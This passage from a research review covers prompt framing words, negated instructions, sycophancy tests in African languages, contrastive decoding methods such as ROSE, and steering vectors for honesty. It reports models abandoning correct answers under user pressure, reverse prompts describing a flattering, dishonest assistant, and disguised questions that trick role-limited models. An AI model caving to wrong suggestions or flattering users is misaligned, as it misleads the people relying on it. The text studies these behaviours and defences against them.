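Xie and colleagues then found that technical terms such as "algorithm" and "protocol", and explicit directions such as "compare and contrast", were more common in the 3,247 instructions with high, steady scores than in the rest. Differences between tasks may explain this result too. "Algorithm" appears mostly in programming questions, so the word may only mark a subject that Qwen-plus handles well.

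Their next experiment provides better evidence, because it changed the prompts. They built a prompt-refining agent, a program that rewrites an instruction by adding technical terms and explicit directions, and tested it on 2,000 samples in each of six areas. The judge model's scores were:

| Area | Average before | Average after | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
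| Code writing | 77.2 | 83.2 | 13.0 | 7.7 |
| Logic puzzles | 73.5 | 80.3 | 14.2 | 9.5 |
| Format conversion | 80.8 | 84.7 | 11.8 | 8.4 |
| Mathematics | 75.7 | 78.5 | 13.1 | 10.1 |
| Health | 83.5 | 81.5 | 8.7 | 4.3 |
| Creative writing | 78.9 | 72.6 | 9.1 | 4.3 |

The results became steadier in every area, but the averages fell for health and creative writing. Xie and colleagues attribute this to the extra constraints, which rule out some of the best answers along with the worst. These two areas also contradict the supposed law, since their scores became both steadier and lower. (The headline figure, a 40.7 percent reduction in "variance" for code, is in fact a reduction in the standard deviation of another measure, which scores overlapping wording.)

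The agent adds detail to requests as well as changing their wording. In one example, it turns a request for a Python function that sorts a list into one that names QuickSort, a specific sorting method. The answers naturally vary less, because most other methods are no longer acceptable. Other rewrites add an expert persona, numbered steps and an output format. The experiment shows that a more detailed request produces more uniform answers, but not how much any single word contributed.

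The creative writing result is a warning about framing words, because a word that makes a model's stories more alike may look like an improvement to someone who measures only consistency.

### Naming the behaviour to show or the one to avoid

A writer who wants short answers can ask for "concise" ones or forbid "verbose" ones. These requests differ slightly because a medium-length answer satisfies only the second. To test whether negative wording is itself a problem, researchers need a requirement they can state precisely in either form, such as an exact word count.

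For *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 short requests with target lengths of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They gave each request to the models with the length requirement in different forms, collected three answers each time and counted the words with a program. The plain form was "Answer using exactly N words". The main results cover 11 models from six companies and exclude two Gemini models because their saved answers were only a few words long whatever the target.

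The plain instruction produced the right number of words in 49 to 55 percent of answers, depending on the round of testing. The table gives each alternative's change in percentage points from the plain instruction in the same round. The two affirmative sentences were tested in a round with nine of the models.

| Instruction | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words | +0.7 |
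| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words | −2.6 |
| Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words | −6.7 |
| Never use more or fewer than N words | −8.6 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words | −10.4 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words | −12.2 |
| Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words | −15.2 |
| The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N | −18.2 |
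| Avoid using any number of words other than N | −20.5 |
| Avoid an answer with a word count different from N | −23.9 |
| Use no word count except N | −30.5 |

Most of the negative forms did worse than the plain one, so a rule such as "say what to do, not what to avoid" would have worked fairly well here, but it doesn't explain the results. "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words" scored almost as well as the plain form, despite containing both "avoid" and "not". "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N" scored 18.2 points lower than the plain form, although it contains no negative. In the nine models that received both, it did only 2.9 points better than "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

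Zhan and colleagues wrote the two affirmative sentences to test explanations other than negation, and conclude that length and the position of the target also matter. The forms still differ in several ways at once. The sentence that puts the number last is also longer than the plain one and begins with a reference to a total.

In the table, the three alternatives that keep the phrase "exactly N words" lost least, those that keep only "N words" came next, and the four that end in a bare number lost most. Models may have learned to respond to "exactly eight words" as a familiar unit, and the negatives may do harm mainly by breaking it up. The experiment did not isolate this possibility, and eleven alternatives are too few to establish it, especially as sentences that keep the phrase tend to be shorter and simpler.

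Ambiguity does not explain the losses. Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether various forms required exactly N words. All five agreed that "no length other than N words" required exactly that for every target, yet models did 12.2 points worse with it than with the plain form.

The averages also conceal opposite results for different models. These are the percentages of correct answers in the nine-model round for two models from Anthropic:

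| Model | Answer using exactly N words | The total number … should be exactly N | Avoid using any number of words other than N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7 | 35.7 | 83.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.3 | 21.7 | 5.0 |

A developer who tested only Opus might decide that "avoid" is harmless and that sentence order is crucial. With Haiku, "avoid" would look disastrous. Another negative form, "Use no word count except N", reduced even Opus's score to 24 percent.

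Some of the failures were near misses. On a question with a target of five words, Haiku answered "Jupiter is the largest planet." under the plain instruction. Under "Avoid using any number of words other than N", it added the word "here" and went over. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered another question with the same target "Au" under "Use no word count except N". A reader might not mind either answer, so a model could score much worse on exact word counts without being much less useful.

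The effect also depends on the requirement. Zhan and colleagues asked six models to use a given keyword exactly once, and success fell from 77.4 percent with a positive instruction to 55.3 percent with a "do not" form and 44.3 percent with an "avoid" form. In most of the additional failures, the models left the keyword out. Putting "avoid" near a keyword may make models tend to avoid the keyword itself. When any length from 8 to 12 words was acceptable, the "avoid" form lowered success by only 8.8 points, and the drop from the "do not" form was too small to distinguish from chance.

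For answers in JSON, a strict data format, the order reversed. The positive form succeeded 13.1 percent of the time and the "avoid" form 20.6 percent. This reversal comes almost entirely from one model, GPT-4o mini, which succeeded 7 percent of the time with the positive form and 55 percent with "avoid". The other five models averaged 14.3 percent with the positive form and 13.7 percent with "avoid".

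Earlier research gives some support to positive wording. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rezaei and Blanco, in which restating negated sentences in affirmative terms helped models to understand them. Understanding a negated sentence is a different task from obeying one, however, and neither experiment used trait words. "Don't be dishonest" differs from "Be honest" in what it permits, because an evasive reply may contain nothing false. It also puts the word "dishonest" in front of the model. Clark's OLMo model, which leaned the same way whether the instruction was to be honest or dishonest, shows that a model may respond to the topic of such a word more than to its direction. (In training data a negated instruction also changes the model itself, which makes it a separate problem.)

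A sensible first attempt is to name the desired behaviour in a short, common phrase, but sometimes the unwanted behaviour is easier to specify. "Don't open with praise" specifies the change more precisely than "be measured" does, and a writer who has seen the model flatter people should try both.

### When a neutral control changes the result

To measure the effect of one phrase, a researcher compares a prompt that contains it with one that lacks it and tries to keep everything else neutral. *AfriSyCo* (Awuni, Gyening and Owusu, 2026) found that a request to check the answer independently has a large effect of its own and changes the effect of other words in the prompt, so it is not a neutral addition.

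They studied sycophancy, in this case the tendency of a model to give up a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. Seven open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions in six African languages. Awuni and colleagues kept the 1,415 cases, drawn from 100 questions, in which a model's first answer was right. They then sent a follow-up message in English that named a wrong option. The message called the option either a "candidate answer" or the "correct answer", and it either included or omitted a request such as "Verify the question independently before answering." The models switched to the wrong option at these rates, averaged over three sets of similar wordings:

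| Follow-up message | No request to verify | Request to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Presents the wrong option as a candidate | 54.1% | 26.8% |
| Presents the wrong option as correct | 74.7% | 67.0% |

The verification request reduced switching by an average of 17.4 points, but the reduction was larger for tentative suggestions (27.3 points) than for confident ones (7.7 points). The measured effect of confidence therefore depends on whether the prompt includes the request. Calling the option correct increased switching by 20.5 points without the request and by 40.2 points with it.

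A researcher who asked the model to verify in every prompt, as a precaution, would report an effect of user confidence about twice as large as one who left the request out. The request did not make the models more gullible, since they still switched less often with it than without it when the user was confident.

The models also had little opportunity to verify anything, because the follow-up told them to reply with the answer only and they could not write out a check first. The request probably worked much as a framing word does, by making the models less inclined to accept the suggestion. It might have a different effect when a model has room to reason.

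Some of the first answers may have been lucky guesses, which a model could reasonably abandon. When Awuni and colleagues asked the questions again with the options in a different order, 611 of the answers were still correct. In those cases, the average effect of confidence was slightly larger, at 34.8 points instead of 30.4.

The switching rate depended heavily on the exact wording. Replacing "Candidate answer: X" with "Correct answer: X" raised it by 42.5 points, averaged over prompts with and without the request to verify. Replacing "Consider X as the candidate answer" with "Treat X as the correct answer" raised it by 20.1 points. The effect also varied by model, from 9.2 points in Afrique-Llama-8B to 47.0 in Qwen3-8B. In a separate test with follow-ups in Twi, a language of Ghana, paraphrasing the confident message reduced Qwen3-8B's switching rate from 70.8 to 4.2 percent in 48 cases.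 Awuni and colleagues treat that result as a failed replication, and it is a good reason not to rely on a single wording.

In another part of the experiment, Awuni and colleagues compared two kinds of follow-up message in the African languages. One only asked the question again, while the other named the wrong option and told the model not to rely on it. Over three rounds of follow-ups, the models chose the wrong option at least once in 14.5 percent of cases when the message repeated the question and in 27.6 percent when it named the wrong option. The messages differ in other ways, but the result fits the suspicion that naming an unwanted answer can make it more likely, even in a warning.

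A template for comparing framing words can have the same problem. Suppose a developer tests "deferential" against "independent" in a template that ends with "Check your answer carefully." That sentence already pushes the model towards independence, and it may strengthen one word's effect more than the other's. Testing both words with and without the sentence takes twice as many runs, but it shows whether they still differ without it.

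## Subtracting the prediction of an opposite prompt

An instruction can raise the score of the desired answer and still leave it in second place. In *PromptCD*, Bi, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2 7B, a small open model, the false statement that the official language of France is English and prompted it to rely on that statement. The logit for "English" rose from 12.2 to 17.1, but the logit for "French" only fell from 19.3 to 17.6, so the model still answered "French".

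Contrastive decoding uses the change in each logit as well as its final value. Subtracting half of each earlier logit from the later one leaves "English" at 11.0 and "French" at 7.9, which reverses the answer. In practice, the scores to subtract come from a second run. Some versions use a weaker model for that run, according to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods. ROSE (Zhong et al., 2024) uses the same model with an opposite system prompt.

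### How ROSE chooses each token

The positive prompt in ROSE is Llama 2's standard system prompt, which describes a "helpful, respectful and honest assistant" and forbids harmful content. The reverse prompt asks for the opposite. A program then repeats four steps until the answer is complete:

1. Run the model on the positive prompt, the user's question and the answer so far, and keep the logits.
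2. Do the same with the reverse prompt in place of the positive one.
3. Multiply the reverse logits by α and subtract them from the positive logits.
4. Choose the token with the highest result and add it to both texts.

Adding the same token to both texts keeps the two runs comparable. If each run continued with its own highest-scoring token, one might soon be partway through a refusal and the other a recipe, and the difference in their scores would mostly reflect the different sentences. But once a shared answer begins "I'm sorry, but", the model may be likely to finish the refusal even under the reverse prompt, so much of the correction probably happens in the first few words.

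Running the model twice per token doubles the computation but slightly less than doubles the time. Bi and colleagues measured 1.65 to 1.79 times the usual time per token for a similar method on three Llama models. Subtracting the predictions also requires access to the model's logits, so researchers have tested these methods on open models.

### When subtraction helps and when it hurts

Suppose the model has only two possible next tokens, one that starts a refusal (desired) and one that starts a harmful answer (undesired). With α at 0.5, two different reverse prompts would give these results:

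| Scores | Desired token | Undesired token | Probability of desired token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive prompt | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 |
| Strong reverse prompt | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.18 |
| Positive minus half of strong reverse | 1.75 | 0.5 | 0.78 |
| Weak reverse prompt | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.57 |
| Positive minus half of weak reverse | 1.1 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Subtraction changes the gap between the two tokens as follows:

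new gap = gap under positive prompt − α × gap under reverse prompt

The desired token therefore becomes more probable only if the reverse prompt gives the undesired token a higher probability than the desired one. The weak reverse prompt doesn't meet this condition, because it still gives the desired token the higher probability, though by a slightly smaller margin than the positive prompt does.

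In the extreme case the two prompts are identical, and the result is z − αz = (1 − α)z. All the logits shrink by the same factor, and with α at 0.5 the desired token's probability drops from 0.62 to 0.56. ROSE always takes the top token, which this shrinkage doesn't change. A program that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities would choose more erratically, with no benefit.

The same algebra explains why α can be too large. When α is 1, only the difference between the two prompts' predictions affects the score. Above 1, the factor (1 − α) is negative, so a token that is likely under both prompts scores lower than one that is unlikely under both. Zhong and colleagues found that accuracy on CValues, a multiple-choice test of responsible behaviour, rose until α reached 0.7 and was lower at 1.1.

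Some later methods add the difference to the positive scores instead. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, use

z₊ + α(z₊ − z₋)

where z₊ and z₋ are the logits under the positive and negative prompts. Identical prompts now change nothing, and the weak reverse prompt raises the desired token from 0.62 to 0.65. As *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) explains, this form separates the strength of the contrast from the overall scale of the logits. *CONCOR* (2026), a benchmark for models that describe images, uses it to compare a true word with an invented one. The true word gains if its score differs more between the two runs than the invented word's does.

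### What ROSE gained

Zhong and colleagues tested ROSE mainly on ten open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, including versions of Alpaca, Vicuna and Qwen. These date from 2023 and are far weaker than current models. GPT-3.5 judged the written answers, and the multiple-choice tests had answer keys. The scores for Alpaca-7B, where higher means safer, were:

| Test | Reverse prompt alone | Positive prompt alone | ROSE |
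|---|---|---|---|
| DangerousQA | 24.0 | 69.0 | 76.5 |
| HarmfulQA | 36.8 | 66.7 | 75.5 |
| XSTest, unsafe questions | 63.0 | 76.5 | 88.0 |
| CValues | 64.1 | 68.8 | 72.5 |

The largest gain was 14 points, for Alpaca-13B on HarmfulQA. Two models with more safety training, InternLM-7B and Qwen-7B, gained only 0.6 and 0.1 points on CValues, but they started at 85 and 89. Llama 2 7B Chat, which also had more safety training, started at 76 and gained 3.7 points.

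Most of the improvement came from the positive prompt alone. Without a system prompt, Alpaca-7B scored 25 on DangerousQA. The positive prompt added 44 points and the subtraction another 7.5. Bi and colleagues found a similar pattern when testing whether Llama 2 7B would answer from a supplied passage. The model gave the passage's answer 43 percent of the time by default, 75 percent with a carefully worded prompt and 76 percent with contrastive decoding. The subtraction reduced answers from memory more, from 15 percent with the worded prompt to 6 percent.

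On DangerousQA and HarmfulQA, the judge decided only whether an answer was harmful, so nonsense could pass as safe. But Alpaca-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, rose from 37 to 43 percent, which suggests that the method did not make its answers nonsensical. Needless refusals are harder to rule out because Zhong and colleagues report XSTest results only for the unsafe questions, not for the 250 safe ones included to detect such refusals.

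### Does the reverse prompt need opposite words?

Zhong and colleagues wrote three kinds of reverse prompt. For the "random words" version, ChatGPT turned the assistant into a pineapple-scented juggler who somersaults. The opposite-word version makes the assistant "unhelpful, disrespectful, and dishonest". The fluent rewrite adds that the assistant flatters people and must obey every command. They also tried subtracting the scores the model gives with no system prompt at all. Alpaca-7B's accuracy was:

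| What ROSE subtracts | CValues | SafetyBench, Chinese | SafetyBench, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary decoding) | 68.8 | 56.4 | 60.2 |
| Scores with no system prompt | 71.4 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| Random words | 71.7 | 56.4 | 59.6 |
| Key words replaced by opposites | 72.1 | 57.0 | 60.2 |
| Fluent rewrite | 72.5 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

On CValues, subtracting the scores obtained with no system prompt gained 2.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the fluent rewrite. It came this close probably because Alpaca-7B was already nearly as unsafe without a system prompt (65.8) as with the reverse one (64.1). On the English SafetyBench, the positive prompt made little difference, with 60.2 percent correct against 59.9 without it. There was therefore hardly any useful contrast to amplify, and subtracting the unprompted scores made the results worse.

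The success of random words on CValues suggests that the subtracted prompt need not name the undesired behaviour. It may only need to omit the safety instruction, so that subtraction amplifies that instruction's effect. The result does not show that any text would work, because the juggler prompt is fluent, copies the sentence structure of the original and describes a character who might give poor answers anyway. It is also only one prompt, and it brought no gain on SafetyBench.

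The choice of words may still matter, since the three written prompts ranked in the same order on every test, but the differences are small. On CValues, the fluent rewrite beat random words by about 13 questions out of 1,712. Eight other rewrites by ChatGPT all improved on ordinary decoding in Vicuna-7B, which suggests that the exact phrasing matters less than having a reasonable reverse prompt.

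Zhong and colleagues also found that the reverse prompts that lowered the CValues score most on their own tended to produce the largest gains when subtracted. This is an easy way to screen candidates for one task, but it can mislead across tasks. With Alpaca-7B, the reverse prompt lowered the DangerousQA score by 45 points and ROSE gained 7.5, while on XSTest the reverse prompt lowered the score by only 13.5 points and ROSE gained 11.5.

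### Replacing the words with learned numbers

A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers before its first layer. In *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) started with a written safe prompt and its opposite, then adjusted these numbers directly, so the learned prompts need not correspond to any words. They used 600 example replies to make one prompt encourage the model to refuse harmful requests and the other encourage it to comply, while keeping normal answers to harmless requests. Learning the prompts took less than three minutes per model.

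Across seven models and five sets of 100 harmful requests, ChatGPT judged 71 percent of replies harmless with the written safe prompt alone. Subtracting the scores the models gave without that prompt raised this to 85 percent, and subtracting the scores they gave with the written opposite prompt raised it to 84 percent. The learned pair of prompts reached 92 percent. As with Alpaca on CValues, subtracting the scores given without a safety instruction provided most of the benefit of subtracting those given with an opposite prompt.

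Zhao and colleagues credit the learned pair's success to a stronger contrast. They tested the idea on versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B that had been through instruction training without safety examples. Averaging their results over three sets of requests gives these proportions of harmless replies, with Llama 2 first:

| Positive prompt | No prompt subtracted as the opposite | Written opposite subtracted | Learned opposite subtracted |
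|---|---|---|---|
| Written safe prompt | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.82 / 0.86 | 0.84 / 0.90 |
| Learned safe prompt | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.88 / 0.98 | 0.95 / 0.99 |
| No prompt | – | – | 0.17 / 0.17 |

("No prompt subtracted" means subtracting the model's scores without a system prompt.)

A stronger opposite prompt helped Llama 2 when the positive prompt was also learned. With the written safe prompt, the learned opposite did no better than leaving the prompt out. Without any positive prompt, most replies were harmful even after subtracting the learned opposite. Subtraction seems to amplify a preference that the positive prompt must first create, so finding a harsher undesired word may not help on its own. Each figure is based on 300 replies, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

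The learned prompts had little effect on general answers overall, but the win rate of one model, Guanaco-7B, against an older OpenAI model fell from 92 to 85 percent. These comparisons used only 100 requests.

### A default prompt or a named opposite

The choice of what to subtract can matter more when the model must behave differently on different questions. Dong and colleagues gave five open models narrow roles, such as medical assistant, in which they should answer relevant questions and refuse others. Some off-topic questions were disguised to trick the model into answering. The researchers subtracted either a default prompt ("You are a helpful assistant") or a named opposite, an "overly helpful assistant" that answers everything regardless of its role. The averages over the five models, with α at 2, were:

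| | Relevant questions answered | Off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction | 82% | 44% | 22% |
| Default prompt subtracted | 56% | 76% | 47% |
| Named opposite subtracted | 91% | 55% | 18% |

Subtracting the default prompt's prediction made the models refuse more questions of every kind, including ones they should have answered. Dong and colleagues write that acceptance of relevant questions stays stable or rises, but in their results table it falls in all five models. Subtracting the named opposite's prediction avoided this, perhaps because models tend to answer relevant questions under both prompts, so the two tendencies cancel.

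They also write that naming the opposite helps particularly with disguised questions, but their figures again contradict this. Refusals of those questions fell below the starting rate in four of the five models at every strength tested. A disguised question may look relevant under both prompts, which would leave little difference between the two predictions to use. On this evidence, the named opposite suits developers who mainly want to avoid annoying legitimate users, while the default prompt suits those more worried about trickery.

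Contrastive decoding can also change which wording of the positive prompt is best. Dong and colleagues tried five versions of the instructions in IFEval, a test of exact requirements such as length and format, on Qwen 2.5 7B. Without subtraction, the strict scores ran from 57 to 64 percent. With α at 1, they ran from 65 to 69 percent, but the best and worst versions switched places. Wording chosen for a plain prompt therefore needs to be tested again with subtraction.

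### Side effects and ways to limit them

Strong subtraction can damage abilities unrelated to the target. Four of the five models in Dong and colleagues' experiment scored lower on IFEval with α at 2 than with no subtraction. Llama 3.1 8B, told to act as a student who is good at maths, solved 65.5 percent of problems instead of 83.5 percent. Bi and colleagues, who use the same subtraction as ROSE, got better results with a subtraction strength of 0.5 than with 0.2 or 0.8 for each of three behaviours.

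Subtraction can also promote an unlikely token, as happened with "Lyon" in the earlier France example. The usual remedy is a plausibility filter, which keeps only tokens whose probability under the positive prompt is at least a set fraction of the top token's. A fraction of 0.1 would keep "Berlin", which has a probability of 27 percent, and remove "Lyon", which has 1 percent.

To check for gibberish, Bi and colleagues measured how often a reply contained either the passage's answer or the remembered one. Without the filter, the rate fell from 78 to 31 percent in Llama 2 7B and from 90 to 62 percent in Qwen2.5 7B. ROSE has no such filter, yet its general answers improved, so the risk varies with the prompts and the task. Other methods restrict the subtraction differently. *SyRuP* (2026) reranks only the model's top candidates and adds a learned score for following the system prompt, and *Thinking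 by Subtraction* (2026) intervenes only where the model is uncertain.

### Contrasting brief with verbose

Luo and Chen (2026), in *DoubtLess*, apply the idea to the long reasoning that some models write before an answer. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the reasoning of the much larger Qwen3-32B under two instructions. One is to go straight to the answer without rechecking anything, and the other is to double-check every step and consider alternatives. The next token comes from

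z(large) + α[z(small, brief) − z(small, verbose)]

with α at 5 and a filter that admits only tokens the large model already finds plausible. The large model's own prompt contains neither instruction, and wherever the two instructions lead to the same prediction, nothing changes.

Over 528 problems in mathematics, science and programming, the method removed 31 percent of the reasoning tokens. Accuracy fell by 0.9 points from 70.8 percent, a difference small enough that Luo and Chen treat accuracy as unchanged. The model's predictions under the two instructions differed mostly after the correct answer first appeared, where the verbose instruction makes words that start another check, such as "But" and "maybe", more likely. On the benchmarks they analysed, 65 to 89 percent of the reduction came after that point. Reversing the sign of α made the reasoning longer, which is good evidence that the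 direction of the contrast matters.

Putting the brief instruction in the large model's own prompt was sometimes as effective as subtraction. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, the instruction removed 30 percent of the tokens and subtraction removed 27 percent. On the harder HMMT 2025, the instruction removed only 13 percent, compared with 31 percent for subtraction. The difference was also large in two other model families on AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. The instruction shortened EXAONE-4.0's reasoning by 8 percent and subtraction shortened it by 25 percent; for Granite-4.2, the reductions were 14 and 40 percent. A developer can try the instruction first, since it requires no extra computation per token, and use subtraction if the instruction has little effect.

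## Turning a pair of words into a direction inside the model

A steering vector is the difference between the two prompts' hidden states, rather than their logits, and it works on later prompts that contain neither word.

### The basic recipe

Fill the gap in "You are ___. What is the capital of France?" first with "honest" and then with "dishonest", and subtract the second hidden state from the first at one chosen layer and token. Averaging the differences over many templates gives the steering vector v. While the model answers a new question, a program adds a multiple of v to the hidden state at the same layer:

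h ← h + αv

An α of zero leaves the model unchanged, a larger one pushes it harder towards "honest", and a negative one pushes it towards "dishonest". The later layers work from the altered state, so the change affects the logits.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers. One template gives the difference (2, 1) and another gives (2, −1), so the average is (2, 0). The average keeps the change in the first number because it was the same in both templates. The changes in the second number cancel because it rose in one template and fell in the other, perhaps because "honest" made one sentence sound more formal and the other less so. In that case, a vector taken from the first template alone would have made every answer slightly more formal.

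Averaging can't remove anything that always comes with the word, such as the praise in "honest" and the blame in "dishonest". If a third number measured approval and rose by 1 in both templates, the differences would be (2, 1, 1) and (2, −1, 1), with an average of (2, 0, 1). Adding more templates would not remove that last 1. Removing it requires a pair of words that both express approval.

How well steering works also depends on which token the hidden states are taken from. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) compares ways of collecting these states in three models, keeping the rest of the method fixed, and reports large differences in how well steering worked. The best states came from points where the model was about to produce or continue the wanted behaviour. This favours templates that end where the answer would begin.

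### From one pair to many

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, computed a vector from a single pair of prompts, which can be as short as "Love" and "Hate". Their method, Activation Addition, pads the shorter prompt until both have the same number of tokens, then subtracts the second prompt's hidden states from the first's at each position. It multiplies the result by a chosen strength and adds it to the hidden states of the user's prompt. A model that had completed "I hate you because" with an insult completed it with a declaration of love when the "Love" minus "Hate" vector was added.

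Turner and colleagues tested the vector for "weddings" minus a blank space on GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019. At the best layer, it raised the share of continuations that mentioned weddings from about 2 percent to over 90 percent. The vector already worked at the first layer, worked best at the sixth and grew weaker after that. They generally found the middle layers most effective, though, so the best layer has to be found by trial.

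They also tried to make models less toxic. On OPT, an older open model, the vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112. A prompting result from earlier research was 0.200, worse than the model's score with no intervention. But OPT had no training in following instructions, so this was hardly a fair test of prompting. On Llama 3 8B, the vector lowered the score only from 0.114 to 0.108, and the comparison includes no prompting result for that model.

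Turner and colleagues have a more general argument for steering. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians would assign a low probability to eloquent mathematics after any prompt, because nothing in its training was both eloquent and mathematical, but steering might bring out both qualities at once. They suspect this but did not test it. Zeng and colleagues found that two vectors sometimes weaken each other, which is some evidence against it.

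Later researchers replaced the single pair with many. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) credits this step to Rimsky and colleagues, whose method is called Contrastive Activation Addition. According to Im and Li, both halves of a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the answer letter for the wanted behaviour and the other with the letter for its opposite. The averaging is the same as in the recipe above, but the method uses no framing words.

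Im and Li proved that, of all possible vectors v, the average leaves the smallest average squared distance between h₋ + v and h₊. In the two-number example, (2, 0) misses each template's difference by 1, so its average squared error is 1. The vector (2, 1) fits the first template perfectly but misses the second by 2, so its average squared error is 2. The proof covers only hidden states, so a vector could bring one set of states very close to another and still change few answers.

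Representation Engineering, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the first principal component of the differences instead of their average. This is the direction in which the differences vary most, which may not be the direction that matters. In the two-number example, the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1) vary only in the second number, so their first principal component is (0, 1), the direction for formality rather than honesty.

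Reversing the order of subtraction for one of the two pairs solves this. The differences become (2, 1) and (−2, 1), which vary only in the first number, so the component is (1, 0). Its sign is arbitrary, so someone has to check which end corresponds to honesty. *AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, describes a version that draws its pairs at random, which also mixes up the order.

Im and Li compared the methods on a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, using two-option questions about seven behaviours, such as refusing requests and accepting correction. On average across the seven, the model chose the target answer 75 percent of the time with the mean difference, 53 percent with the principal component and 57 percent with a vector taken from a trained classifier. The mean difference did best on every behaviour. In their plot for accepting correction, the principal component was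 almost at right angles to the difference between the two kinds of answer, as in the example. Their formula for the component always subtracts in the same order, so shuffling the order might have improved its results.

### How AntiPaSTO trains a direction

Clark objects that all of these methods find a direction that separates honest prompts from dishonest ones, but that moving the model along it may not change its answers. AntiPaSTO therefore trains the change instead of calculating it by subtraction.

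A person supplies the words "honest" and "dishonest" and some template sentences, which a program combines into 800 pairs of prompts. Each prompt stops before the answer, so the model writes nothing during training and nobody marks one answer as better than another. Clark contrasts this with methods that require a human judgement for every example. After training, a person also has to supply a small set of questions to find out which setting is the honest one.

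What the program trains is an adapter, a small set of added numbers that modifies the model's weights while the originals stay fixed. It acts on the tables of weights that write each layer's output into the hidden state. Any such table W can be split into a rotation, a stretch along each axis and another rotation, written W = U S Vᵀ. The adapter changes the stretches a little and inserts a small extra rotation R:

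W(α) = U (S + αΔS) R(α) Vᵀ

The model is unchanged when α is 0. At −1, the extra rotation is exactly the reverse of the one at +1, so a single adapter can steer the model in either direction.

During training, the program runs each pair of prompts at all three settings. At 0, the difference between the "honest" and "dishonest" hidden states gives a reference direction d. The program then measures how that difference changes at +1 and at −1, and calls the changes δ₊ and δ₋. The core of the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible, is

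cos(δ₊, d) × cos(δ₋, d)

where the cosine is 1 for two arrows pointing the same way and −1 for two pointing in opposite ways. If d is (2, 0), δ₊ is (1, 0) and δ₋ is (−1, 0), the product is −1, the best possible. If both settings produced (1, 0), it would be +1, the worst. Another factor discounts any change outside a small set of directions that Clark selects as relevant to the contrast.

In effect, this loss trains one setting to widen the gap between the two prompts' hidden states and the other to narrow it. A plain steering vector added at that layer would shift both hidden states equally, so it would leave the gap unchanged and not improve the loss. Widening the gap between two prompts may not change the answer to a question that contains neither word, so the case for the method depends more on its test results than on its derivation.

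Two limits keep the training from breaking the model. The coherence limit caps how much probability the adapter may move between next tokens, and allows more movement where the model is unsure:

limit = 0.3 × √(H + 0.1)

The entropy H measures how evenly the model spreads its probability. When the model is certain of a token, H is 0 and at most about 9 percentage points can move without a penalty. In the invented France example, with 72 percent on "Paris" and 27 on "Berlin", the limit is about 26 points, just enough to make "Berlin" the more likely answer. The second limit is that, compared with the unmodified model, one setting must raise the preference for one answer over another, and the opposite setting must lower it.

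### What Steering F1 counts

Clark tested the adapter on DailyDilemmas, a set of 1,360 everyday moral dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with values such as loyalty and self-interest. One dilemma is whether to report a colleague who uses company resources for a personal project. The model answers yes or no at each setting, and the prompt doesn't include the words "honest" or "dishonest". Clark added control questions that honesty should not affect, such as sums and a choice between blue and red.

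The measure, Steering F1, counts the answers that flip:

net = correct flips − wrong flips (or 0 if this is negative)

precision P = net / (net + flips on control questions)

recall R = net / number of honesty questions

F1 = 100 × 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose that 30 of 100 honesty answers flip in the intended direction, 10 flip in the wrong one, and 20 control answers also flip. The net is 20, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.2 and the score is 29. With no wrong or irrelevant flips, the score would be 46. With 30 wrong flips, it would be 0, the same as for a method that changes nothing. Clark also gives more weight to flips of answers the model was sure of and corrects for weak effects, so readers can't recompute the published scores from simple percentages.

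For Gemma-3-1B, a very small open model, the results were:

| Method | Steering F1 | Honesty answers flipped | Flipped the wrong way | Control answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 | 29.9% | 1.9% | 47.0% |
| Simple prompting ("You are honest" or "dishonest") | 4.5 | 10.0% | 1.3% | 13.4% |
| Mean difference or principal component | 0.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AntiPaSTO scored almost seven times as high as prompting, and few of the dilemma answers it flipped went in the wrong direction. But it also changed nearly half of the answers to control questions about things like sums and colours, a larger share than it changed on honesty.

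The arithmetic vector that scored zero flipped no answers, right or wrong, so it may have been too weak. The same kind of vector scored 6.1 on Qwen3-4B, more than twice the score for prompting, so it does not always fail.

### Other models, other values and luck

| Model | AntiPaSTO | Simple prompting | Arithmetic vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 38.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
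| Gemma-3-12B (best of several attempts) | 43.9 | 17.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 11.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 2.6 | 6.1 |
| Qwen3-14B (best of several attempts) | 25.7 | 0.0 or 8.3 | 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (best of several attempts) | 9.4 | 19.9 | 0.4 |

(Clark gives two different prompting scores for Qwen3-14B.)

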